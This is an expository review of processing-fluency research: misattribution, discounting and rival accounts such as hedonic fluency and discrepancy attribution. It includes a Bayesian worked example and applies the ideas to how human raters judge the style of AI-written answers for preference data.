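# Why easy reading feels like good writing: misattribution and discounting accounts of processing fluency

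## Processing ease, attribution and discounting: the basic ideas

Processing fluency is the felt ease of perceiving, reading, recalling or understanding something. Its opposite, felt difficulty, is called disfluency. Psychologists study both because people rely on them when judging other things. A sentence that is easy to read tends to seem truer, more familiar and better than one that is hard to read, even when the ease comes only from clear print.

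A rater, a person who scores or compares answers from AI systems, might compare two answers to a question about a drug's side effects. Both are correct and equally complete, but one is easy to read and the other has a sentence that the rater must read twice. The rater marks the first as better. The developer pools thousands of such judgments, known as preference data, and uses them to train models to give the kind of answer raters chose.

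Whether the rater judged well depends on why the first answer was easy to read. It may have put its points in a sensible order, or it may have been easy only because the rater had already read forty answers in much the same style that morning. The two cases can feel the same to the rater. One family of theories holds that people credit such ease to whatever they are judging, and that the ease stops influencing their judgment once they see another cause for it. If so, a rater who came to recognize a model's habitual style might stop counting its smoothness as quality.

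### Where ease comes from

Dark letters on a pale background, a plain typeface and legible handwriting all make text easier to read. Readers process word pairs that often occur together more easily than rare pairs, and a sentence is easier to read when the one before it sets it up. A second reading usually takes less effort than the first. Ease also depends a lot on the reader, who may already know the subject, be short of sleep, or be working in a second language. Raters of AI answers show a similar preference for common wording, called typicality bias. When two answers are equally good at the task, raters tend to favor the one to which a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) assigns higher probability.

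Several of these causes do bear on quality. A well-ordered argument is easier to follow, so ease is fair evidence of good writing as long as nothing else has produced it. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, compare ease to school grades, which people use as a sign of intelligence. People cannot observe intelligence, truth or fame directly, so they have to infer them from signs, such as grades or ease, that accompany them only some of the time.

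Researchers often separate perceptual fluency, the ease of making out a thing's physical form, from conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping its meaning. The common view has been that the two feel much alike and push judgments in the same direction. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, dispute part of this view. They argue that when both kinds are present, people can tell them apart and use the one that suits the question, judging truth by ease of understanding and beauty by ease of seeing. They also grant that people will often use one in place of the other when they have nothing better to go on. The distinction is of limited help to the rater, because a well-argued answer and an answer full of over-familiar phrases are both conceptually fluent.

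According to *Relative Processing Fluency*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, judgments depend less on how easy something is to process than on whether that ease changes or differs from what the person expected. Two answers shown side by side create this kind of contrast, so a rater may well notice smoothness that they would hardly have noticed in either answer alone.

### Misattribution, discounting and augmentation

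The mere exposure effect, which the social psychologist Robert Zajonc made famous in 1968, is that people like something more simply because they have encountered it before. On the fluency account, the earlier encounter makes the thing easier to process the next time, and people mistake that ease for a merit of the thing itself.

Misattribution means crediting a feeling to a cause that did not produce it. A rater who has read forty answers in the same style may find the forty-first easy to read because the style is familiar, and conclude that it is well written. The rater really did read it with little effort, but is wrong about why. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and attribute the ease of a well-written text to having seen the style before.

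Discounting means giving a feeling less weight as evidence for one cause because another cause is known or suspected. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, illustrate the reasoning with a lawn. The owner of a new sprinkler system finds the grass wet in the morning and assumes that the sprinklers ran, but becomes less sure after reading in the newspaper that it rained overnight. The sprinklers may well have run too, since rain doesn't stop them, but the rain is enough to explain the wet grass.

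The idea is older than fluency research and comes from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain events and one another's behavior. Edward Jones and Keith Davis argued in 1965 that an action supports a firmer conclusion about a person when few other explanations for it come to mind. Harold Kelley generalized this kind of reasoning into the discounting principle, which is that people give a cause less credit for an effect when other plausible causes are also present. Shaklee and Fischhoff explain the reasoning behind the principle in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*. People learn from experience that any of several causes may be sufficient to produce a given event, so the role of a cause is fairly clear when it is the only one present but becomes ambiguous when there is a second.

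Kelley's companion rule is augmentation, which here means giving a feeling more weight because it arose despite something that should have prevented it. A rater who easily follows an answer while a drill is running outside has more reason than usual to credit the writing for that ease.

Shaklee and Fischhoff propose a principle of minimal causation, in which people look for causes until they have enough to explain an event, then ignore or dismiss the rest. They doubt that ambiguity makes people discount. On Kelley's account, merely learning that a second cause was present should lead a rater to give the writing less credit, but on Shaklee and Fischhoff's, the rater must also accept that this cause contributed. If they are right, "you have seen this style before" would be a weaker prompt than "this felt easy because you have seen the style before".

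People do not always discount when they could. Khemlani and Oppenheimer summarize a 1998 review by John McClure, who traced some of the apparent evidence for discounting to the way researchers asked the question. Many had used a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so giving more credit to one automatically meant giving less to the other. Many of the effects disappeared without that constraint. Asking raters whether an answer felt easy because of its quality *or* because of its familiarity creates the same problem.

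### A worked example

We can use a hypothetical example to calculate how much discounting would be reasonable. Suppose that before reading an answer, a rater thinks it is as likely to be well written as not, so good writing has a prior probability of 0.5. Another possible cause of ease, such as earlier exposure to the style, also has a prior probability of 0.5, whether or not the answer is well written. The answer feels easy to read with probability 0.1 if neither cause is present, 0.7 if only one is, and 0.9 if both are.

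At first the rater does not know whether the unrelated cause is present. If the writing is good, the chance of ease is the average of 0.7 and 0.9, or 0.8. If it is not, the chance is the average of 0.1 and 0.7, or 0.4. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(good | ease) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67.

If the rater learns that the unrelated cause is present, the chance of easy reading becomes 0.9 with good writing and 0.7 without it, and the probability of good writing falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 0.56. If the rater learns instead that the cause is absent, the probability of good writing rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.88.

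| What the rater knows about the other cause | Chance of ease if writing is good | Chance of ease if it is not | P(good), text feels easy | P(good), text does not feel easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| It is present | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| It is absent | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

How strongly ease indicates good writing depends on the ratio between the two chances of ease. Ease is twice as likely with good writing as without it in the first row, about 1.3 times as likely in the second, and seven times as likely in the third. The last column is the same in every row because, with these numbers, a lack of ease is equally strong evidence against good writing in all three situations.

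The figure of 0.67 applies to a careful rater, who does not know whether another cause is at work but allows for the possibility. A careless rater, who does not think of another cause, arrives at 0.88. If another cause is in fact present, that higher figure reflects misattribution. On learning of the other cause, both raters should arrive at 0.56, so the careless rater's judgment drops about three times as far. A large drop after a warning may therefore show how little the person had allowed for another cause beforehand.

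The probability of 0.88 comes from ruling out an unrelated help. Augmentation in the stricter sense needs a hindrance, such as the noise of the drill. Suppose the help is absent and the noise cuts the chance of ease to 0.4 for good writing and 0.02 for the rest. The probability of good writing, given ease, is then 0.95. If the noise had halved both chances, to 0.35 and 0.05, their ratio would still be seven and the probability still 0.88. A hindrance makes ease stronger evidence of good writing only if it cuts the chance of ease by a larger proportion for bad writing than for good.

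All this describes how raters should judge, and nobody supposes that they do the arithmetic. Khemlani and Oppenheimer point out that models of this type specify what a reasoner should compute but not how the mind reaches an answer, so they cannot explain why people sometimes don't discount at all.

### Why a reversal needs something more

Learning of the other cause lowered the rater's probability of good writing from 0.67 toward the prior of 0.5, but not all the way. As long as the causes are independent and good writing does not make ease less likely, ease can never lower that probability below the prior. In the extreme case, the other cause makes ease equally likely whatever the quality of the writing, say 0.9 either way. Ease is then no evidence of quality, so the probability is exactly 0.5.

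Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a return to the starting level "explaining away" and reserve "discounting" for a fall below it, though they acknowledge that many authors use the terms interchangeably. Fluency researchers generally use "discounting" for any loss of weight, which is the sense used here. The distinction still matters because a fall below the starting level needs a separate explanation.

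One possible explanation is overcorrection, in which a person suspects an influence, adjusts for it, and goes too far, biasing the judgment the other way. Another is that the person has come to interpret ease differently. Unkelbach and Greifeneder treat interpretation as a separate step, which follows once people have connected the ease with something. They give the example of a crime novel reader who clearly feels that one suspect is guilty but, knowing that authors plant false trails, takes that feeling as a sign that the suspect is innocent. Similarly, a rater who had come to regard polish as a sign of padding would still treat ease as evidence about the text, but as evidence against it.

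The second cause may itself be evidence of poor quality, in which case the two causes are not independent. This can look like a reversal even though ease still raises the judgment of quality. Suppose that only 30 percent of texts in a familiar style are well written. Recognizing the style lowers the probability of good writing to 0.30 before the reader takes ease into account. With the other numbers unchanged, ease then raises it to 0.36, and a lack of ease lowers it to about 0.13. All three probabilities are below 0.5, but the easy text is still judged more likely to be well written. A source label, which tells readers that a human or an AI wrote the text, could lower ratings in the same way without any discounting of ease.

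For this reason, the useful measure in an experiment is the gap between judgments of easy and hard material, and how that gap changes when people learn of another cause for the ease. In the worked example, the gap starts at 0.42. If people discount, it shrinks to 0.31, and it would shrink to zero if the other cause explained the ease completely. If they learn that the other cause is absent, the gap grows to 0.63. It also grows if they learn that something was making the text harder to process. The third possible result is a reversal, in which people rate the easy text below the hard one.

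## The view that ease is a nonspecific feeling credited to whatever is being judged

According to the misattribution view, ease feels much the same whatever produces it. When a sentence is easy to read, readers notice the ease but not its cause. They attribute the ease to the sentence because that is what they are attending to. Depending on the question they have in mind, they then use it to judge whether they have seen the sentence before, whether it is true, or whether it is any good. Memory researchers developed this view in the 1980s, and social psychologists studying moods arrived at a similar one.

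### Familiarity as a conclusion about ease

The memory researcher Larry Jacoby and his colleagues proposed that people infer familiarity, without conscious reasoning, from how easily they process something. Things are usually easier to process the second time, so ease is a fairly good sign of an earlier encounter. On this account, a name feels familiar when people process it easily and credit the ease to the past, not simply because it stirs a stored memory. Whittlesea (1993), in *Illusions of Familiarity*, extended the idea to feelings about how pleasant a past event was, how long it lasted and how recently it happened. Conceptual fluency could influence these feelings even more than perceptual fluency did.

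If familiarity is a conclusion, it can be mistaken. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had students read a list of names aloud, then mixed those names with new ones and asked which were famous. The famous names, such as Satchel Paige and Christopher Wren, were only moderately well known, so that students would have to go by how familiar a name seemed. The other names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, did not belong to well-known people. In the first experiment, students called 25 percent of the unknown names famous if they had read them earlier, and 13 or 14 percent if they had not.

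In the next two experiments the first list held only unknown names, and the researchers told the students so. Anyone who remembered reading a name could therefore be sure it was not famous. Some students also had to listen for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits, either while reading the list (second experiment) or during the fame test (third experiment).

| Unknown names that students called famous | Read earlier | New |
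|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, full attention | 19% | 31% |
| Second experiment, listening to digits while reading | 27% | 17% |
| Third experiment, full attention | 13% | 18% |
| Third experiment, listening to digits during the fame test | 28% | 14% |

Having read a name made students with full attention less likely to call it famous, and distracted students more likely to. Jacoby and colleagues concluded that reading a name had made it more familiar to both groups, but that the distracted students often failed to recollect where the familiarity came from. For the second experiment, they also estimated that when students failed to recognize a name, having read it raised the chance that they would call it famous by 20 percentage points in both groups.

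This is not quite discounting, because people who remembered a name knew not only why it felt familiar but also that the person was unknown, which is reason enough to rate the name below a new one. The first experiment comes closer to a test of discounting. Half the names on that list were famous, so remembering a name offered another explanation for its familiarity without indicating whether the person was famous. Students who had read the list with full attention later recognized 65 percent of the names on it, against 43 percent for the distracted students, but reading a name raised fame judgments by about as much in both groups. If recognizing a name were enough to make people discount its familiarity, the effect should have been smaller among the students who recognized more names.

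The participants may not have been thinking about the list while they judged fame. Jacoby and colleagues point out that people are more likely to recognize an item when asked to than to use that recognition to check another judgment. A rater who could pick out a model's style if asked might likewise fail to think of it while scoring an answer.

### From familiarity to liking

In the early 1990s the psychologists Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino applied similar reasoning to the mere exposure effect. In their perceptual fluency/attributional model, when people do not trace the ease of processing a repeated thing to the earlier exposures, they credit it to the most available explanation. If they have just been asked how much they like the thing, they credit the ease to liking it, and if asked about another quality, they would credit it to that quality. The ease need not be pleasant for this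 to happen. People who know about the exposures can correct for them, so the effect should be strongest for things people do not recognize.

The model was partly a response to Zajonc, who argued in 1980 that preferences need no inferences. Bornstein and D'Agostino agreed that people can come to like something without remembering it, but held that they do so through an unconscious inference.

Mantonakis, Bernstein and Loftus, in *Attributions of Fluency*, draw out a difference between the two kinds of judgment. Whether something is old or new is exactly what a memory test asks about, so a person who credits the ease of an old item to memory is right. For most judgments of pleasantness it is beside the point, and a person who credits the same ease to pleasantness is wrong. (They allow an exception for wine.)

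They also report that the consumer researchers Angela Lee and Aparna Labroo objected in 2004 that nobody had directly tested misattribution on liking itself. Whittlesea had supported his claim about pleasantness with findings on loudness, brightness and similar qualities. The objection seems a little harsh, since Bornstein and D'Agostino had published preliminary tests in 1994, but there was certainly less evidence on liking than on memory. According to Fang (2007), most marketing studies had nevertheless used the misattribution model to explain the mere exposure effect. Fang thought it unclear whether the model explained the effect better than the hedonic fluency view, which holds that ease is itself mildly pleasant and raises liking without any inference about its cause.

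### Feelings as information

Experiments in the early 1970s found that people like someone more if they meet them while feeling good for an unrelated reason. The social psychologist Gerald Clore wondered why, in that case, we do not all fall in love with the paymaster. In *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, Schwarz (2010) recalls how this question led him and Clore to two experiments, which they published in 1983.

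In the first, participants sat in an odd little room and wrote about a happy or sad event from their lives. The researchers told some that the room might make them feel elated and others that it might make them feel depressed. Participants then rated their satisfaction with life. Sad participants who could blame the room for their mood were as satisfied with their lives as people whose mood the researchers had left alone, which is discounting. Those who felt sad in a room that was supposed to elate them gave their mood extra weight, which is augmentation. The leading theory of the time was that a sad mood lowers satisfaction ratings by bringing sad memories to mind, in which case beliefs about the room should not have mattered.

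In the second experiment, interviewers pretending to call from out of town telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People reported less satisfaction with their lives when it was raining, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

Schwarz and others later extended the theory to emotions, bodily sensations and the ease of thinking. Its main claim is that people use feelings by the same rules as any other information. They give a feeling more weight when it seems relevant, and less when they know a lot about the subject or have other evidence. They stop using it when they believe something unrelated caused it, even if that belief is wrong, as it was in the first experiment, where the room had no special effect on anyone's mood.

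Schwarz objects to critics who conclude from such experiments that relying on feelings is always a mistake. Researchers induce unrelated feelings because they cannot otherwise separate the effect of a feeling from the effect of the thing that produced it. In ordinary life, the thing being judged often produces the feeling, and the feeling is then good information.

In this theory, people assume by default that the feeling is about the text, and need conscious thought only to discount or augment it. Hurried or distracted people should therefore rely on their feelings more, and Schwarz cites evidence that time pressure increases the influence of mood. The third fame experiment also fits, since the students who mistook familiarity for fame were those who had to listen for digits while judging.

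Both 1983 experiments found discounting only for bad moods; people in a good mood ignored the alternative explanation. Schwarz and Clore first suggested that most people feel mildly good most of the time, so only a low mood seems to need explaining. Schwarz later argued that low moods encourage the careful thinking needed to search for causes. If ease resembles a good mood in this respect, people should question it less readily than difficulty. For example, a rater will probably wonder why a sentence was hard to read, but may not wonder why a whole text was easy.

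### Why people mistake the source

Schwarz (2018) argues in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* that people are very sensitive to ease and difficulty but insensitive to where these come from. He gives three reasons why one feeling can influence so many judgments. First, different causes of ease produce similar experiences, and nothing obvious in the experience identifies the cause. Second, people hold many lay theories, everyday beliefs about what makes thinking easy or hard, and any of these could explain the experience. Third, the question they are trying to answer brings one such theory to mind, and once that theory gives them a satisfactory answer, they tend not to look for another.

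The lay theories are mostly true. People go wrong when they reason backward, as the careless rater in the worked example did, from "familiar words are easy to read" to "this word was easy to read, so it must be familiar", without considering what else could have made it easy.

The best evidence for this account comes from pairs of experiments that mirror each other. Schwarz (2004), in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, describes one such experiment, published by Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard in 1990. They showed people a rapid series of words and then tested their memory with words that were easier or harder to make out. People were more likely to say that a word had been in the series if it was clear, because they mistook its clarity for a sign that they remembered it.

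Other researchers produced the reverse error. People judged that a word stayed on the screen longer or looked clearer if they had already seen it. Michael Masson and Isabel Caldwell got a similar result without showing the word beforehand. After participants completed the sentence "An archer shoots a bow and ...", the word "arrow" seemed to stay on the screen longer. Jacoby and others played sentences against background noise, and listeners rated the noise as louder when the sentence was new to them. The listeners found sentences they had heard before easier to make out and credited the difference to the noise.

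In these experiments, people mistake clarity for memory or memory for clarity, depending on which question they are asked. This would be hard to explain if each cause of ease produced its own recognizable feeling. The feelings may still differ slightly, with people ignoring the difference. Vogel and colleagues, who think people can tell perceptual from conceptual fluency, could accept most of these results on that basis.

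Schwarz adds that the memory illusion disappeared when participants knew the experimenters were varying the clarity of the words. They still saw some words more clearly than others, but no longer took clarity as a sign that they had seen a word before.

Schwarz and Jing Xu asked people to recall either two details of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which is easy, or ten, which is hard. Compared with people who recalled ten, those who recalled two placed the bombing more recently when first asked for its date, and rated it as more important when first asked how important it had seemed at the time. So the same difficulty could suggest either that the event was long ago or that it had not mattered much, depending on the question.

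The first answer then affected the second. People who had attributed their difficulty to the passage of time said the bombing had been very important to them. Schwarz suggests that they were impressed to have remembered so much about something so distant, a form of augmentation. Those who had attributed it to low importance dated the bombing as more recent.

### Noticing, attributing and interpreting

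Unkelbach and Greifeneder divide the process into three steps. A person must notice the ease, connect it with the thing they are judging, and then decide what it means for that judgment.

They suppose that the mind continuously monitors its own workings, much as the body monitors blood sugar, and that people notice the result only when it stands out. This would explain why ease matters most when it changes or is unexpected. In their example, people at breakfast don't notice how easily they recognize their own family, but they would notice a stranger at the table. They cite experiments in which Alice Dechêne and colleagues asked people to judge the truth of statements. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones when a list mixed the two, but the difference disappeared when a list held only repeated statements or only new ones. Similarly, a rater whose whole batch of answers came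 from one model might stop noticing how smooth they were, without having explained the smoothness to themselves.

In the second step, attribution, people settle on a cause for the ease or difficulty they felt. Someone who struggles to think of words with "r" as the third letter may blame the task, a headache, or noise in the next room. They use the difficulty to judge the words only if they blame the task. Unkelbach and Greifeneder think that people pick whichever cause stands out most, and that this is usually the right one. They are more optimistic than Schwarz, who emphasizes how easily people get the cause wrong.

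In the third step, interpretation, the person decides what the ease or difficulty means. Someone who attributes difficulty to the task might conclude that such words are rare, or that their vocabulary is poor.

Many researchers treat attribution and interpretation as one step, and write that people "attribute" ease directly to truth or fame. Unkelbach and Greifeneder object that people can agree about where a feeling came from and still draw opposite conclusions from it. In one example they use, Piotr Winkielman and Schwarz asked people to recall either four or twelve childhood events, then told some that unpleasant memories are hard to retrieve and others that pleasant ones are. Among those who had struggled to recall twelve events, people told that unpleasant memories are hard to retrieve rated their childhood as less happy than people told the opposite. Both groups could trace the difficulty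 to the effort of remembering, and differed only in what they took it to mean.

If the steps are separate, the effect of ease on a judgment can disappear in two ways, even when the person has noticed the ease. Suppose a rater learns that the rating website showed one answer in larger, sharper type than the other. They may now attribute the ease to the type and stop treating it as evidence of the answer's quality. A second rater still attributes the ease to the writing but has come to believe that any model can produce smooth prose, so they no longer take smoothness as a sign of a good answer.

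A researcher could tell the two raters apart by asking them further questions. The first should stop using ease for any judgment about the answer, including whether it is true and whether a machine wrote it. The second has only changed their mind about what ease implies for quality, and might still take it as a sign that the answer is true or that a machine wrote it.

Earlier exposure is harder to classify. Schwarz would treat it as an unrelated cause, like rain or an odd room. But Unkelbach and Greifeneder list "a recently encountered name" among the possible *meanings* of a name that is easy to read, alongside a famous name and a frequent one. On that reading, a rater who thinks "this is easy because I have seen the style before" has reinterpreted the ease rather than attributed it to something other than the text. The distinction is therefore least clear for the mere exposure effect and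 for raters who recognize a house style (the recurring wording, structure and tone of one model or model family).

### What could prove the view wrong

With so many lay theories available, a researcher could probably explain almost any result after the fact. Unkelbach and Greifeneder raise this concern about their own model and respond by making predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Their boldest prediction is that people attribute and interpret a given experience of ease only once. If ease has led someone to judge a statement true, it should not also make them like the statement more. Schwarz appears to expect the opposite, since he thinks people are likely to find the same thing both beautiful and true because it is easy to process. In 2004, however, he had predicted strong order effects, reasoning that explaining a feeling in one way usually makes it uninformative for other questions.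 The Oklahoma City results support the importance of order, though there the feeling still informed the second judgment, with a different meaning. Raters who score the same answer for accuracy, clarity and overall quality could provide a test. On the strict version of the view, ease should raise only the first score they give, provided that one score does not influence the next.

The view would also be hard to defend if ease turned out to be several different feelings. Unkelbach and Greifeneder point out that the similar effects of clear print, repetition and rhyme don't prove that ease is one feeling, as researchers have often argued, because different causes can have the same effect by different routes. They prefer to teach people a new meaning for ease from one source and see whether they apply it to ease from another. In an experiment by Unkelbach, people who had learned that statements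 in easy-to-read colors tended to be false went on to distrust statements that were easy because of repetition. Researchers disagree about how reliably such lessons carry over, and if they never did, the feeling would be hard to call nonspecific.

For discounting, this view's most important prediction is that people should stop relying on ease once they know its true source. A false explanation should have the same effect if people believe it. In a 1985 study that Schwarz describes, a frightening message did not change the attitudes of people who attributed their fear to a pill's side effects. The message had more influence than usual on people who expected the pill to calm them. By the same reasoning, a true explanation should make no difference if someone does not believe it or does not think of it at the time.

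After people reject the feeling, Schwarz expects them to turn to other information if they have it, as the participants in the odd little room could do with everything else they knew about their lives. If they have nothing else to go on, they may try to subtract the influence of the feeling and overcorrect. Researchers can therefore fit the theory to an effect that persists, disappears or reverses, unless they establish beforehand that people noticed the ease, accepted the explanation for it and had other grounds for judging. If all three conditions hold and people still rate the easy text higher by as much as before, misattribution cannot be producing the difference.

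## Rival accounts: pleasant ease, reduced uncertainty, violated expectation and learned meaning

Misattribution is only one explanation for why people favor what is easy to process. Ease may be pleasant in itself, or people may like what they recognize. They may respond only to ease they did not expect, or they may have learned from experience what ease usually means. These explanations can each account for many of the same findings, but they make different predictions about what happens when people learn why something was easy.

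### Ease as a pleasure

In a 2003 chapter, *The hedonic marking of processing fluency*, Winkielman, Schwarz, Tedra Fazendeiro and Rolf Reber set out the hedonic fluency view, which treats ease as a small pleasure. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) suggests why ease might feel good. Someone who processes a thing easily is probably about to recognize it, is making few errors, or knows enough to make sense of it. Ease can also suggest that the thing is familiar and therefore unlikely to do harm. People then mistake this pleasure for their reaction to the thing itself.

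Bornstein and D'Agostino, by contrast, took ease to be neutral until people explain it. Winkielman and Cacioppo, in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, point out that the two views make different predictions. If ease is neutral, it should strengthen whatever reaction people are looking for, so people watching for negative reactions to a picture would report more of them when the picture is easy to see. If ease is pleasant, it should strengthen only positive reactions. Winkielman and Cacioppo's evidence that ease is pleasant was faint activity in the muscles people use to smile.

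The hedonic view applies to things people have seen only once as well as to things they have seen repeatedly. In an experiment that Reber and colleagues describe, Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed people a word before each picture. People liked a picture best after a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock), and least after an unrelated word ("snow" before a desk).

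People can discount ease on this view too, but only by attributing the pleasure to another source. Winkielman and Fazendeiro repeated the experiment with strange background music. They told some participants that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and these participants still preferred the pictures that followed related words. They told others that the music might affect how they felt about the pictures, and the preference disappeared.

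This result is a problem for the misattribution view in its original form, which predicts that people who could attribute the ease to the music would stop attributing it to the pictures. A defender could reply that the participants did not think of recognizing a picture as something "coming to mind", and so never connected the warning with what they felt. But if the hedonic account is right, telling a rater "this felt easy because you have seen the style before" might not remove the effect of ease on the rating, because it leaves the slight pleasure of reading unexplained.

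In a newer version of the view, *Fluency shapes evaluations*, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that efficient processing can affect judgments even when people feel no ease. Repeated faces, for example, look happier to people than new ones. This suggests another reason why explanations might fail, since a person who simply sees a happier face has no feeling to explain.

In *Mere Exposure*, Zajonc argues that neither recognition memory nor perceptual fluency can explain the mere exposure effect. His own theory, as Chenier (2010) summarizes it in *On the Cognitive Origins of Aesthetic Pleasure*, is that a new thing arouses opposed tendencies to approach it and to avoid it. When nothing bad happens, only the tendency to approach grows stronger, so the person likes the thing better the next time. Zajonc regards this as a form of conditioning in which the absence of anything unpleasant acts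 as a reward. He adds that exposure has such effects in other species and even before birth, and that the good feeling can spread to things the person has never encountered.

Reber and colleagues consider their view compatible with Zajonc's. People can often sense how easily they are processing something before they know what it is, so ease could be an early sign that the thing is not new and needs no caution. But Reber and colleagues expect the mere exposure effect to disappear when people are aware of the source of the ease, whereas Zajonc's mechanism involves no inference, so knowing about the exposures should make no difference.

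### Liking what one recognizes

The uncertainty reduction account goes back to Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity and art, and to David Stang, who developed a similar idea in the 1970s. A new thing leaves people unsure of what it is and what to expect from it. When they meet it again, they recognize it and feel less uncertain. This feels pleasant, so they like the thing more. The consumer researcher Angela Lee later defended this account, and in 1994 she tested it against misattribution.

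On this account, knowing that something has been repeated should not make people like it less. It may even make them like it more, because people who are sure they have seen something before should feel the least uncertainty about it. The misattribution account predicts the opposite, that the mere exposure effect should be strongest for things people don't recognize. Researchers can therefore test the two accounts against each other by comparing how much people like the repeated things they recognize with how much they like the ones they don't.

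The account has a narrower scope than the others. It explains why people like repeated things, but it explains less well why they like pictures that are easy to see only because of strong contrast. One could extend it to these pictures by arguing that clear pictures leave less doubt about what they show, but then it becomes hard to distinguish from the hedonic view, in which successful recognition is one reason ease feels good.

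In experiments that Chenier reports, participants first tried to make sense of an incomplete passage or picture, then rated the full version. The less complete the first version was, the more they liked the full one. A simple preference for ease would predict the reverse, because a more complete preview should, if anything, have made the full version easier to process. Chenier attributes the result to relief at the end of the effort and joy at having succeeded. The result fits uncertainty reduction well, since participants who saw less at first had more uncertainty to resolve. But they also went from greater difficulty to ease, and may have enjoyed that contrast.

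Chenier wrote this dissertation under Winkielman but rejected the idea that prior exposure creates liking without inference. After reviewing the literature and running further experiments, he concluded that people consciously use ease, a feeling of familiarity or outright recognition to decide what they like. If that is correct, a rater who recognizes a model's house style might dismiss the familiarity as irrelevant, or might prefer the answer because they know what to expect.

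### Ease that exceeds expectation

Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams proposed that people respond to the difference between how easily they process something and how easily they expected to. This account, discrepancy attribution, is the source of Unkelbach and Greifeneder's example of the family at breakfast. In a similar example from Reber and colleagues, a dentist seems strikingly familiar in an airport but not in the dental office.

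According to *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis* (2001), people constantly evaluate how coherent their processing is. When its quality differs from what they could expect, they look for a cause. If they attribute the difference to past experience, the item they are processing feels familiar.

Whittlesea and Williams's best evidence came from an experiment in which people read aloud real words such as "bottle", awkward nonwords such as "tlamnic", and nonwords such as "phrawg", which look odd but sound like a real word. People took longer to read words like "phrawg" than real words, but more often believed wrongly that they had seen them earlier in the experiment. If these errors depended on the level of ease, the real words should have produced more of them. Reber and colleagues mention that people also find nonwords like "phrawg" pleasant, so surprising ease may affect liking as well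 as memory.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2009), in *Mix me a list*, extended the idea to truth and liking. In their truth experiment, repetition mattered only in lists that mixed old and new items. In the second experiment, people rated how much they liked kanji, the Chinese characters used in written Japanese. They preferred the characters they had seen before only when new ones appeared in the same list. Repetition should have made the old items easier to process in either kind of list, so ease alone was not enough to produce these effects.

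The same group's 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies also supports this. In the second session, the gap in credibility between repeated and new statements was larger than the repeated statements' gain since the first session. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from new statements losing credibility beside the repeated ones.

Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, found much the same for pictures, and also asked people how easy the pictures were to see. In their first experiment, 32 people saw clear line drawings and another 32 saw drawings covered with visual noise. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the ease of seeing them at about 6.2 on average and the second at about 5.3. But the first group liked the drawings no better, with average ratings of 3.8 and 3.9. In a second experiment, 33 people saw both kinds of drawing and liked the clear ones more. People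 could evidently tell that a drawing was easy to see without comparing it to a harder one, but their liking depended on the comparison.

One objection is that people fit their ratings to whatever they have been shown. Someone who sees only noisy drawings may rate a typical one at the middle of the scale, however much they like it. The ease ratings in Forster and colleagues' study did differ between the groups, so people do not always adjust this way, though they may do so more for liking than for ease. Evidence that contrast matters also does not show that surprise does, because participants halfway through a mixed list presumably expect some items to be easier than others.

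Winkielman and colleagues reject the idea that ease feels good only when it is surprising. They argue that two push-ups are easy and enjoyable and twenty are unpleasant, whatever one expected, and that people go on liking familiar foods that hold no surprises. They add that unexpected ease can disappoint, as when a puzzle turns out too simple. These are fair points about pleasure in general, but they are analogies, whereas the experiments with kanji and line drawings tested liking directly. The hedonic theorists also grant that surprise matters. Reber and colleagues explain the old idea that beauty lies in "simplicity in complexity" by supposing that people enjoy ease most when they expected difficulty.

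Expecting a particular thing can make it easier to process, which is different from expecting the ease itself. In a study that Winkielman and colleagues describe, people found androgynous faces easy to process and liked them when they only had to spot a face, but found them hard to process and disliked them when they had to sort the faces into men and women. Knowing a model's style may therefore make its answers easier for a rater to read, and also make the rater less impressed by that ease.

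If discrepancy attribution is right, warning people about the source of the ease should have a different effect before reading than after. Reber and colleagues note that an obvious cause, such as a conspicuous pattern of repetition, lets people predict how easy something will be, so the ease is less likely to stir any feeling. A warning before reading should do the same. A warning after reading comes too late to prevent the surprise and can only change what the person attributes it to. An exaggerated warning could also backfire. A rater who expects a very smooth answer and gets a fairly smooth one might mark it down because it was harder to read than expected, without deliberately correcting for ease.

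### Ease whose meaning people have learned

None of this fully explains why people take ease as a sign of truth rather than falsehood. Schwarz attributes this to the lay theories people apply, and a defender of the hedonic view could argue that pleasure inclines people toward favorable judgments. Christian Unkelbach proposes that people have learned from feedback what ease usually goes with.

Unkelbach and Greifeneder base this account on psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on perception. People cannot sense distance directly, so they use cues. For example, near objects hide those behind them and seem to pass faster than distant ones when seen from a moving train. Brunswik distinguished between how well a cue indicates what a person wants to know and how much weight the person gives it. Ideally the two match, because people find out when they have misjudged a distance and adjust the weight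 they give the cue.

A juror might find a witness's testimony easy to follow, believe it, and later learn from other evidence that the witness was truthful. After enough such experiences, the juror comes to treat ease as a sign of truth. The juror is mostly right to do so, because people tend to hear true statements from more sources than false ones, and true statements fit better with what they already know. Both make a statement easier to process.

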